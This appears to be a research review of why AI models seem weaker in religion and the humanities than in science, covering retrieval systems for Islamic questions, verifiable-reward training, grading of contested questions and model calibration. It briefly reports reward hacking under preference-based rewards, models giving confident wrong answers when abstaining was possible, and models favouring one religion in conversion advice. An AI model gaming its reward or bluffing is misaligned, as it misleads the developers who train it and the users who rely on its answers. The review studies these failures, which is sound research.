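But retrieval may not explain all of the improvement. The ethics score rose by 11 points, even though that test measures agreement with accepted Islamic values more than recall of obscure facts. Fanar-Sadiq also has detailed instructions and uses several other models for particular steps. The developers tested their own system, and GPT-4.1 graded the written answers.

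### Ansari and a stronger underlying model

In *Ansari*, Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) describe the Islamic assistant they developed, which combines a leading general model with search. The model can search the Quran, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law and a commentary on the Quran. It reads the results and can search again, up to ten times, before it answers. The developers instruct it to cite only hadith that the search has found.

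In May 2026, Ansari led the public ranking for *IslamicMMLU*, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash without search.

| System | Quran | Hadith | Fiqh | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 99.5% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.3% | 93.0% | 89.1% | 93.8% |

The overall difference of 0.4 points is far smaller than the 16-point gap between Fanar and Fanar-Sadiq. A model that already recalls almost the whole Quran has little to gain from looking it up. Ansari did better on hadith, where its search returns the collection and the authenticity grade along with the text.

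Ansari's lower fiqh score could come from a different model, unhelpful search results or both, because the ranking does not compare the same model with and without search. Kadous and colleagues say that Ansari now runs mainly on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a backup, but they don't say which model produced the scores in the ranking. They also give no scores for either model without search.

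Search made even less difference on the written legal questions in *IslamicLegalBench*. The version of Ansari built on Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64.5% right, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67.7% and 65.6% without search. An earlier version built on a Claude model scored 66.9%, about a point above Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, though it may have used a different Claude model. Ansari and GPT-5 also produced invented or wrong content at almost the same rate (21.4% and 21.3%).

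Ansari may have searched the wrong books. Its legal encyclopedia has about 18,000 pages, but the questions are about what particular authors wrote in particular texts. An encyclopedia can describe the Hanafi position accurately and still list different conditions from those in the answer key. Ansari scored only 43.6% on the tasks of moderate difficulty, which include listing conditions. This result doesn't rule out missing knowledge as the cause, because the search may not have supplied the text needed to answer.

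### What retrieval repairs

Retrieval helps most when the answer is a short passage in a source the system can search, and the underlying model can't already produce it. Quran verses meet both conditions for Fanar, but Gemini 3 Flash can already produce them without retrieval. Retrieval helps much less when the relevant book is missing or the retrieved passage leaves out the needed detail.

It also doesn't guarantee that an answer will stay close to the sources. Kadous and colleagues report that people found no invented content in Ansari's answers to 34 questions during Ramadan. That is encouraging, but a system that invents content in 8% of its answers would have about a 6% chance of giving 34 answers with no invented content. Users of Ansari have also complained about incorrect answers, questions it did not answer and replies that got stuck in loops. It once gave the previous year's dates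 for Ramadan.

Researchers could estimate how much of the gap between science and religion comes from missing knowledge by testing one model on both subjects, first from memory and then with the correct page supplied. Suppose it scored 90% in science and 60% in religious law from memory. If the pages raised those scores to 95% and 92%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 3, so failure to recall the facts would explain most of the original gap. If science rose to 95% but religious law only to 70%, the gap would still be 25 points, and the main problem would be how the model used the text or how the researchers graded its answers.

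## Does training on checkable answers favour science?

Training on checkable answers probably favours science on questions that need calculation, but there is little evidence that it leaves a large gap between science and the humanities. In a comparison of DeepSeek models, history scores rose almost as much as science scores. Some small reasoning models are much weaker in history than in science, possibly because they can store fewer facts.

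### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs questions whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question:

1. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its own reasoning and final answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
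3. The software works out how far each reward is above or below the average for the 16 attempts.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

advantage = (r − m) / s,

where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the average reward of the group and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. Then *m* is 0.25 and *s* is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout, which this example leaves out.)

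The program doesn't check the reasoning, so training tends to reinforce any habit that leads to more right answers. DeepSeek trained one model, R1-Zero, with this method alone. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write much longer answers and re-examine its work.

If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of getting at least one right. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to 15%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists rare successes among the main difficulties of this kind of training. Rare successes also make the training a poor way to teach obscure facts, because a model that never read a fact will rarely produce it by luck.

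### Which answers a program can check

Answers in mathematics and code are easy to check because a program can compare a number with the answer key or run the code on test cases. DeepSeek used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic questions. There was no humanities category, though some logic questions required general knowledge.

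A program can't grade an essay on the fall of Constantinople in the same way, because two good essays may share hardly any sentences. Even short answers are hard to grade when people can word them differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) describes two ways to train on such answers. A second model can judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, or training can reward reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable.

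But how easily an answer can be checked doesn't depend only on its subject. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, while the number of verses in a chapter of the Quran is as easy to check as a sum. Developers can also train models on multiple-choice questions in any subject. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) reports that an earlier project, General-Reasoner, collected training questions from the web in fields including history, finance and physics. The shortage of humanities questions in DeepSeek's training was therefore partly a choice.

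### Reasoning and recall

Longer reasoning helps most when a model can derive the answer instead of recalling it. In a calculation, the model can build each step on earlier ones and can often detect a mistake.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between models' direct answers and their answers after reasoning step by step. The table shows the average gain from reasoning.

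| Type of task | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning, such as following an algorithm | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logic | 6.9 |
| All other tasks | 0.7 |

They also ran their own tests with 14 models. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain from reasoning first came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. These results are now dated, because most of the models reasoned only when prompted and had not had the training that DeepSeek describes. But in Cacioli's 2026 results for two Qwen models, reasoning first also helped far more in formal reasoning than in the humanities.

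Newer studies suggest that some reasoning helps recall too. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, mostly with simple factual questions. All three recalled more with reasoning on. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on one test still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest came mainly from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. If it invented some of those facts, its answer was more likely to be wrong.

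Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts a model has stored but can't recall directly from facts it has not stored. In models built to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored.

Having a model reason for longer improves accuracy much less than switching reasoning on. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned about factual questions without access to documents. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. On one test, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 percentage points when it reasoned for longer.

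Most of the new errors came from questions the models had previously declined to answer. In one case, a small OpenAI model first wrote that an award might date from 2005, then reasoned its way to fairly high confidence and gave the wrong answer. Long reasoning may therefore do more harm than good when someone asks about an obscure ruling or a minor historical figure.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that rewards for verifiably correct answers can teach them to recall more. So reasoning may help less with factual questions partly because developers have trained it so much on mathematics and code.

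### The DeepSeek models on SuperGPQA

If training on checkable answers favours science, it should raise science scores more than history scores. *SuperGPQA* reports results for four related DeepSeek models. V3-Base had only pretraining. DeepSeek turned it into the chat model V3 with ordinary post-training. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, and R1 had several further stages of training.

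| Discipline | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 30.1% | 48.3% | 59.9% | 63.7% |
| History | 30.1% | 47.2% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Literature and arts | 33.7% | 45.2% | 56.9% | 52.5% |
| Philosophy | 38.6% | 43.2% | 63.7% | 63.1% |
| Law | 37.2% | 51.1% | 66.8% | 65.2% |

From V3-Base to R1-Zero, scores rose by 29.9 points in science and 28.5 in history. DeepSeek's training questions had no history category, so the gain in history is good evidence against the idea that such training helps only the subjects it covers. Scores in literature and the arts rose less, by 23.2 points.

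The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because V3-Base saw five worked examples before each question and the other models saw none. A model with only pretraining may also know an answer but fail to give it in the required form. V3 is a fairer baseline because the researchers tested both it and R1-Zero without examples. R1-Zero scored higher than V3 by 11.6 points in science, 11.4 in history and 11.6 in literature and the arts. With only 674 history questions, the margin of error on the history difference could be as large as 5 points, but a big advantage for science is unlikely. V3 had its own post-training, however, so this isn't a before-and-after comparison.

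R1-Zero was also trained on multiple-choice science questions, and *SuperGPQA* is a multiple-choice test. Learning to rule out wrong options could raise the model's scores in every subject without making it better at answering open questions, such as why an empire fell.

R1 did better than R1-Zero in science but worse in history and literature. This may be because DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 800,000 sample answers, three quarters of them in mathematics and code. If so, the choice of examples is a more likely cause of the drop than the rewards. But the drop in history was only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

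### Small models

OpenAI's small reasoning models look like much better evidence for the claim. On *SuperGPQA*, o1-mini scored 51.1% in science and 26.3% in history, and o3-mini had an equally large gap.

But according to OpenAI (2024), o1-mini went through the same reinforcement learning process as the larger o1, which scored about 61% in both subjects. If that process were enough to cause a large gap, o1 should have one too. OpenAI says o1-mini differed from o1 in that its pretraining concentrated on STEM and its knowledge of dates, biographies and trivia was only about as good as that of GPT-4o mini, another small model.

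Small size is a plausible explanation, since small models retain fewer facts and history questions often depend on particular facts. The same training could then raise science scores a lot and history scores very little, without damaging the model's knowledge of history. The published scores can't separate the effects of size and pretraining.

Alibaba's QwQ, another early reasoning model, had a similar but smaller imbalance. It scored 8.1 points higher in science than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model from the same developer, but 1.2 points lower in history. The two models may differ in more than their reasoning training, so this is only weak evidence that the rewards caused the imbalance.

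### Does mathematical training carry over to other subjects?

Controlled experiments can help here because researchers choose what goes into the training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone. They rewarded one copy for right answers and trained another to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, including its reasoning.

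| Test | Before | After rewards | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Both copies improved in mathematics and science, but the imitating copy became much worse at the other two tasks. This suggests that how developers train a model can make it lose abilities outside mathematics, even when the subject matter is the same. None of the tests covered history, religion or literature.

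*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer. The researchers compared 18 open models, most of them small, with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Average accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on others. The researchers also trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 questions each. Gains carried over between mathematics and code, but not from either to law, finance or medicine.

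The two studies started from different kinds of model, which may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues chose models that could already give coherent answers. Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only been pretrained, and it scored just 10% when tested on questions about a passage. Training on mathematics may have taught it to answer questions properly, which would help in any subject. V3-Base could have benefited in the same way, so its large gain in history may not reflect better historical reasoning.

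Of the subjects Hu and colleagues studied, law is the closest to the humanities, though many people wouldn't count it as one of them. Their result is a reason to doubt that mathematical training helps with interpretation, but history and religious studies would still need their own tests.

### Rewards for open-ended answers

Developers can also reward answers to questions that have no simple answer key. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with verifiable rewards, using the same number of training prompts. Verifiable rewards improved reasoning but did far less for open-ended conversation. Training on open-ended prompts with a reward model produced large gains in conversation, reasoning and code. Developers may therefore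 be able to make a model good at both reasoning and conversation without sacrificing much of either.

A model trained with preference-based rewards can learn to get higher scores without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek used these rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because using them for longer could cause reward hacking.

A scoring guide, or rubric, makes the standard more explicit. Suppose a historian writes one for an essay on the fall of Constantinople:

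| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Explains the role of Ottoman artillery | 3 |
| Discusses the city's small population and lack of money | 2 |
| Discusses the limited help from abroad | 2 |
| Supports its main claim with evidence | 3 |

If a model acting as judge finds that an essay meets the first and last criteria, the reward is 6 out of 10, or 0.6. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a verifiable reward as the simplest case of this method, in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

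Scoring guides can also catch faults that an answer key misses. A model that picks the right Maliki ruling but supports it with an invented hadith would earn full marks from a program that checks only the ruling, whereas a guide could include a separate criterion for the hadith. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such guides, describes a similar approach in mathematics that penalises false steps even when they lead to a correct answer. It also reports a study in which combining verifiable rewards with scoring guides worked better than using either alone.

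The results so far provide little evidence about the humanities. *Rubrics as Rewards* concentrates on medicine and science, and the experiments in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) cover only medicine. Medical advice can be open-ended, but doctors may agree more often than literary critics on what a good answer needs.

Training on a poor measure of answer quality could even make a model worse. In the Polish history exams that Trzoss and colleagues studied, essay marks hardly depended on whether the essay argued for the side the question asked for, so training on those marks would do almost nothing to teach a model to argue for that side.

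### How strong is the case?

The case that training on checkable answers favours science is fairly strong for calculation but weak for science as a whole. Biology and medicine also depend heavily on recall, so rewarding models for solving equations may improve their answers in these subjects no more than in history. Any advantage for science should therefore be largest on tests with many calculations, such as *SuperGPQA*.

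Researchers could test the claim by training one copy of a model on checkable physics questions and another on the same number of checkable history questions in the same format, then testing both copies in both subjects. If the history-trained copy improved in history as much as the physics-trained copy improved in physics, developers could narrow the gap by changing the mix of questions. If it improved much less, the limit would more likely be what the model learned in pretraining. The experiment should include both written-answer and multiple-choice questions.

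## What if a question has no single right answer?

Two readers can disagree about whether a model's answer is correct without either making a mistake. Such disagreements may account for some of the apparent weakness of models in religion and the humanities. Graders can score accuracy on questions about what a text says or what a named tradition teaches, but usually not on questions about which tradition to follow or whether a religious claim is true.

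### Four kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | Can graders score accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| What a text says | Which Gospel contains the parable of the Good Samaritan? | Yes: Luke |
| What a tradition teaches | What is the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation? | Yes: it is a duty of the community as a whole |
| Which tradition to follow | Must I pray in congregation? | Only if the question names a tradition |
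| Whether a tradition's claim is true | Did Jesus rise from the dead? | Not without taking a side |

The Shafi'i example comes from Abdelaal and colleagues. The Maliki school only recommends praying in congregation, while the Hanbali school makes it a duty for each individual, so "Must I pray in congregation?" has several valid answers. Islamic scholars expect such disagreements and don't treat them as a failure of knowledge, according to *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026).

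Even a question about a named school can be hard to grade. Atif and colleagues point out that *wajib*, a term for a duty, has a special meaning in the Hanafi school but means the same as *fard* (obligatory) in the others. Their grading instructions did not account for this difference, so a grader could have misjudged an answer that used the term.

### A test of preference among schools

Abdelaal and colleagues use 800 questions to test which school of Islamic law a model's answers favour. Each question has four options, each correct according to a different Sunni school. An unbiased model should therefore pick each school about 25% of the time. A model strongly biased towards the Hanbali school could lead a follower of the Maliki school to adopt Hanbali rulings without realising it.

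Gemini 3 Flash split its answers almost evenly among the schools of Islamic law. GPT-5.1 picked the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time, and the models built for Arabic picked the Hanafi answer 32% to 33% of the time. The researchers suggest that the Arabic models learned from sources in the Gulf, where they say Hanafi law predominates. This explanation is doubtful because Saudi Arabia and Qatar mainly follow the Hanbali school.

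To check whether chance could explain a model's choices, the researchers calculated

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where *O* is how often the model picked a school, *E* is how often it would with an even split, and Σ means adding up the results for the four schools. They had 26 models to test, so they used a strict threshold, which works out at about 14.9. They report that only Claude Opus 4.5, at 16.06, exceeded it.

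This result is inconsistent with the reported percentages if all 800 answers counted. GPT-5.1 would have picked the Hanbali option 285 times instead of the 200 expected from an even split, which alone adds 85²/200, or 36.1, to the total. The 515 answers for the other three schools add at least 12, so the total is at least 48, three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.5. The Arabic models would also have exceeded the threshold.

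The researchers may have run only about a quarter of their law questions. Gemini 3 Flash's detailed law scores match 182 right answers out of 203, 177 of 199, 166 of 180, 155 of 178 and 28 of 35. These total 708 of 795, or 89.06%, which is exactly its published score, although the researchers report that score for 3,200 questions. If they also used only about 200 of the 800 questions in the preference test, GPT-5.1's χ² could be as low as 12, and the paper's verdict would make sense. GPT-5.1 might still favour Hanbali law, but the evidence would be much weaker.

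The test also depends on the four options being four different rulings. In the question about marrying without a guardian, three of the four options reject the marriage. A model that rejected the marriage and chose among those three at random would never pick the Hanafi option and would pick each of the others a third of the time. An even split doesn't prove fairness either, because random guessing produces one. Because the prompt called for a single letter, no model could give the most useful answer, that the ruling depends on the school.

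Models often mention disagreement when they can write freely. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) examined models' answers about whether Islam permits music, a question scholars dispute. Phrases such as "difference of opinion" and "context matters" recurred, and the advice was usually moderate. But the models differed in their positions and in how certain they sounded.

### When the graders share a creed

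The choice of graders can decide which model comes first. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organisation, published its *AI Christian Benchmark* in 2025. Seven Christian scholars graded seven chatbots on seven questions that people often type into Google, such as "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" A score of 65 or more means that an answer broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, an ancient statement of belief that most churches accept, and 80 or more means that it reflects historic Protestant creeds.

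Graham, in *AI Christian Benchmark*, a summary of the results, gives these overall scores:

| Chatbot | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 |
| Perplexity | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 59 |
| Grok 4 | 52 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 |
| Llama 3.7 | 40 |

The scores measure how closely a chatbot's default answers match one form of Christianity. The Gospel Coalition reports that every platform can score 100 when the prompt names the creed to follow, so the scores don't measure how much a chatbot knows about Christianity. They also don't measure whether an answer is true. An accurate account of Catholic teaching might score below 80 because it isn't Protestant.

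When asked whether Jesus rose from the dead, DeepSeek answered that believers consider it a fact and many scholars consider it highly probable. Llama answered that there was little empirical evidence either way and that belief depended largely on faith. The Christian scholars ranked DeepSeek well ahead on this question, but a panel of secular historians might have preferred Llama's answer. Muslim scholars might have objected to DeepSeek's answer, since most Muslims believe that Jesus was not crucified.

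"What is the gospel?" averaged 66, and no other question averaged above 57. The Gospel Coalition suggests that the web has plenty of good text on the subject. It may also help that the question is about what Christianity teaches, so a model can satisfy the graders by describing the teaching without endorsing it.

The Gospel Coalition blames the differences between chatbots mainly on "alignment", the training and rules that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. But the chatbots also differ in size, training text and use of web search, and seven questions can't separate these causes. The headline finding has also changed. The 2025 report counts three platforms that guide readers away from Christianity and two that present all sides, whereas the slides in G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) count two that guide readers away and three that present all sides.

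Results on other religious tests also depend on the standard their designers choose. The *Flourishing AI Insights Report* from Gloo, a company that makes technology for churches, describes one benchmark for general well-being and another that rewards biblical grounding and theological coherence. The same answer could score well on one and badly on the other.

*JaleesBench* uses Islamic texts to judge advice on everyday dilemmas, on a scale from −1 to +1. GPT-5.5 scored +0.28 when the prompt didn't mention the user's religion and +0.73 when it said that the user was a practising Muslim. Much of the first score's shortfall from +1 therefore came from missing information about the user.

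### How often do models mention religion?

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, the study of unprompted mentions of religion, used a benchmark called AllFaith. A consortium of Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities released it in May 2026. The universities are respectively Latter-day Saint, Baptist, Catholic and Jewish, according to Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026).

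The benchmark includes questions such as "How can I get over my depression?" An answer scored 1 if it mentioned religion, even as one item in a list, and 0 if it didn't. The mean score was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. According to Axios, US adults expected religion in 45% to 59% of answers, depending on the topic, but models mentioned it in 5% to 16%.

The benchmark's design exaggerates the difference, because the researchers kept only the 150 of 343 questions with the greatest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers. Across all 343, people's average rating was about 3 on a five-point scale, meaning that an answer would "maybe" refer to religion.

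The survey also didn't ask what people wanted from a chatbot, only what they would expect in an answer to a question that came up "in conversation between two ordinary people". The researchers acknowledge that the human and model scales are not directly comparable.

Some of the scoring is debatable. A model that answers "How old is the universe?" with "about 13.8 billion years" scores 0 unless it also mentions religion. In another example, GPT-5.4 advises someone who regrets past mistakes to consider talking to a "spiritual advisor", among others, and the paper presents this as an answer with no religious content.

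The paper also contradicts itself about where religion is missing. Its summary says that models mention religion more readily in answers about abstract questions, such as the meaning of life, than in answers about grief or marriage. But its results by theme show more mentions for grief than for meaning and purpose. The two statements may group the questions differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

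### Fault or proper restraint?

Leaving religion out of advice is arguably a fault because many people use religion to cope with ordinary life. In Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), lead researcher David Wingate says that about 75% of the world's population has a religious identity. He told Axios that models suggest talking to parents, friends and therapists, but not to a pastor, rabbi or imam. A model that regularly recommends secular help but leaves out religious help isn't neutral between them. Even non-religious people in the survey rated religion as moderately relevant.

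The argument against bringing up religion is that the user didn't ask about it and the model usually doesn't know what the user believes. Someone grieving for a child may find an unprompted suggestion to pray hurtful, and a list of suggestions from six religions may be little use to anyone. A religious user can easily ask for religious advice, and the *JaleesBench* results suggest that models then give much better answers by that tradition's standards. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether people should put such questions to AI at all.

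AllFaith recommends a compromise in which a model mentions religious support as one option or asks whether the user wants advice from a religious perspective. That seems reasonable for questions about grief or guilt, but it would be intrusive in an answer about the age of the universe.

Steering people toward one religion over another is harder to defend as restraint. Religion News Service reported that in a related study by the consortium, nearly every model favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses when users asked about converting. This resembles favouring one school of law over another. There is no single right answer to which religion someone should join, but researchers can check whether a model treats similar requests alike.

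### Spiritual and scientific testimony

Models also seem to use different standards for religion and science when they judge whom to believe. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reports three experiments on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first experiment used meaningless New Age statements. People found them more credible when they came from a scientist (4.34 out of 7) than from a spiritual leader (3.69). Each model answered as itself and in the role of the survey participants, which gave 12 comparisons. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten and tied in two. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary, the models favoured the scientist in ten of the 12.

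When a trusted expert admitted that the mechanism behind a belief was "a mystery", people's confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models played the same people, confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points for the scientific beliefs but hardly changed for the religious ones.

The third was set in an invented village where one man had forecast the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in only 10. The men then endorsed natural or spiritual explanations for local events, such as a fever blamed on goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground. Five of the six models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed them. His endorsement raised their ratings of spiritual explanations by less than 6 points. The difference remained in four of the five when Guan told them that spirits existed in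 the village, which suggests that the models' initial disbelief in spirits doesn't fully explain it.

These results aren't error rates, because the experiment doesn't establish what caused the fever, and skill at predicting a river is arguably better evidence of knowledge about goat pens than about ghosts. The study is also small, with two statements of each type in the first experiment and eight pairs of explanations in the third. It measured numerical ratings, so models might behave differently when giving advice. Guan suggests that the pattern could come from the training text, from post-training that teaches models to treat religious beliefs respectfully, or from both.

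### Contested questions in history and philosophy

History and philosophy raise the same problem, with schools of thought in place of religious traditions. A grader can check whether a model correctly describes Kant's view that lying is always wrong. But if the question is whether Kant was right, a grader who marks the answer right or wrong is taking a side. A good essay could defend either view, so the grader would have to assess the argument instead.

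Disagreement doesn't make every answer acceptable, though. Llama 3.7 usually began its answer to "Was Jesus a real person?" by saying that scholars still debate this. Historians generally agree that he existed, so this was misleading whatever the grader's religion. Philosophers have no comparable consensus on "Does God exist?", so a model that presents the main arguments fairly may be giving the best available answer.

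Science has contested questions too, such as how to interpret quantum mechanics, but exams mostly cover settled results. If a researcher compares settled science questions with contested religious ones, a model can seem weaker in religion even if it has learned both subjects equally well, so a fair comparison needs settled questions from both.

### Scoring questions with several valid answers

The simplest solution is to name the tradition in the question. "Can she marry without a guardian?" has no single right answer, but it can be rewritten as "What is the Hanafi ruling on marriage without a guardian?", which has one. But users often leave the tradition out, and a test that always names it can't show how a model handles their questions.

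Another method is to accept any answer that a recognised tradition supports. *SAHM* (2026), an Arabic benchmark that covers Islamic finance, does this for disputed questions. It found significant disputes in 289 questions, or 14.4% of those examined. The share was 22% for zakat (obligatory almsgiving) and 8% for riba (interest). If the answer key followed one school and a model followed another that disagreed on all 289, the model would lose 14.4 points without making a mistake. That loss is as large as many of the gaps between subjects.

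If graders accept any valid ruling, a model can get full marks for presenting one school's view as the only one. Graders can avoid this by scoring whether the answer attributes each ruling to the right school. The table applies three methods to the question about marriage without a guardian. Only Hanafi law considers such a marriage valid.

| Answer | Key based on Hanafi law | Any valid ruling | Schools described correctly |
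|---|---|---|---|
| "It is valid." | Right | Right | 0 of 4 |
| "It is invalid." | Wrong | Right | 0 of 4 |
| "It is valid for Hanafis but not for the other three schools." | Right | Right | 4 of 4 |
| "It is valid for Malikis but not for the other three schools." | Wrong | Right, if the grader ignores the school names | 2 of 4 |

Only the attribution score separates the third answer from all the others. Scoring attribution also matches how human scholars work. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* explains that they place a ruling within a line of interpretation. The answer key would still need a specialist in each school, and the graders would need agreed definitions of terms such as *wajib*.

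Graders can score answers about whether a religion's claims are true by checking how accurately they describe each position and whether the model treats religions alike. A researcher could ask a model whether Jesus rose from the dead and whether Muhammad received revelations from God, then compare how strongly it qualifies each answer. If the model writes "Christians believe" about the resurrection but states as fact that Muhammad received revelations, graders can mark the inconsistency as a fault without deciding which religion is true.

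## Do models know in which subjects they are likely to be wrong?

Models know only to a limited extent in which subjects they are likely to be wrong. A model's confidence, whether stated or measured from the probabilities it assigns to its own words, usually separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. But in two 2026 studies, confidence did this no better in science than in the humanities. Neither study tested religious rulings. Many leading models also guess when they could say that they don't know.

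A model's warnings that it may be wrong are useful because they show people which answers to check. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions about Maliki law wrong but marks those 30 answers as doubtful, the user can check them with a scholar. If it sounds equally sure of all 100 answers, the user has to either check them all or trust them all.

### Calibration and confidence discrimination

Calibration and confidence discrimination measure different things, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models.

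| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence in its right answers | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence in its wrong answers | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 88% |
| Confidence discrimination | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all 100 of its answers 90% confidence, so a user can't tell which 10 are wrong. Model B is overconfident by 8 points on average, but a user can remove all 20 of its wrong answers, and none of its 80 right ones, by discarding every answer given with 60% confidence.

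Confidence discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a model gives three right answers with 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half, which is why Model A gets 0.5.

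Discrimination depends only on the order of the confidence values. If the model lowered all five by 30 points, its calibration would change but its discrimination would still be 0.83.

### A score that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, measures whether models hold back when they don't know. It has 6,000 questions with short, exact answers in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer without search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues calculate

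index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions,

where "all questions" includes partly correct answers and abstentions. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones gets 0.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64%, so it gave wrong answers to 64% of the remaining 61%, or about 39% of all questions, and its index was about 0. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and its index was about −10.

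Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models in the paper, 4.8, although it got only 36% of answers right. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got 16% right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Together these give an index of about −6, which is still better than GPT-5's.

A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index and rank fourth, despite being useless. The most cautious model tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

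### Which models led in which domains

The model with the highest index varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics, and GPT-5.1 led in business.

These rankings can't show whether models in general were less reliable in the humanities. Jackson and colleagues chart the scores by domain, with the best model in each domain in green and the worst in red. They rescale each domain separately, which removes any difference in difficulty between domains. The index values below are invented.

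| Invented example | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 40 | 10 |
| Middle model | 20 | −10 |
| Worst model | 0 | −30 |

If every model scored 30 points lower in the humanities, the two columns would still have the same colours. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, uses the same kind of chart.

The firm made 600 of the original questions public, so a researcher could calculate scores by domain without rescaling them. But Jackson and colleagues warn that this set is too small for reliable results on single domains. They also used models' answers to ensure the questions were hard enough, and such filtering can hide a gap between subjects.

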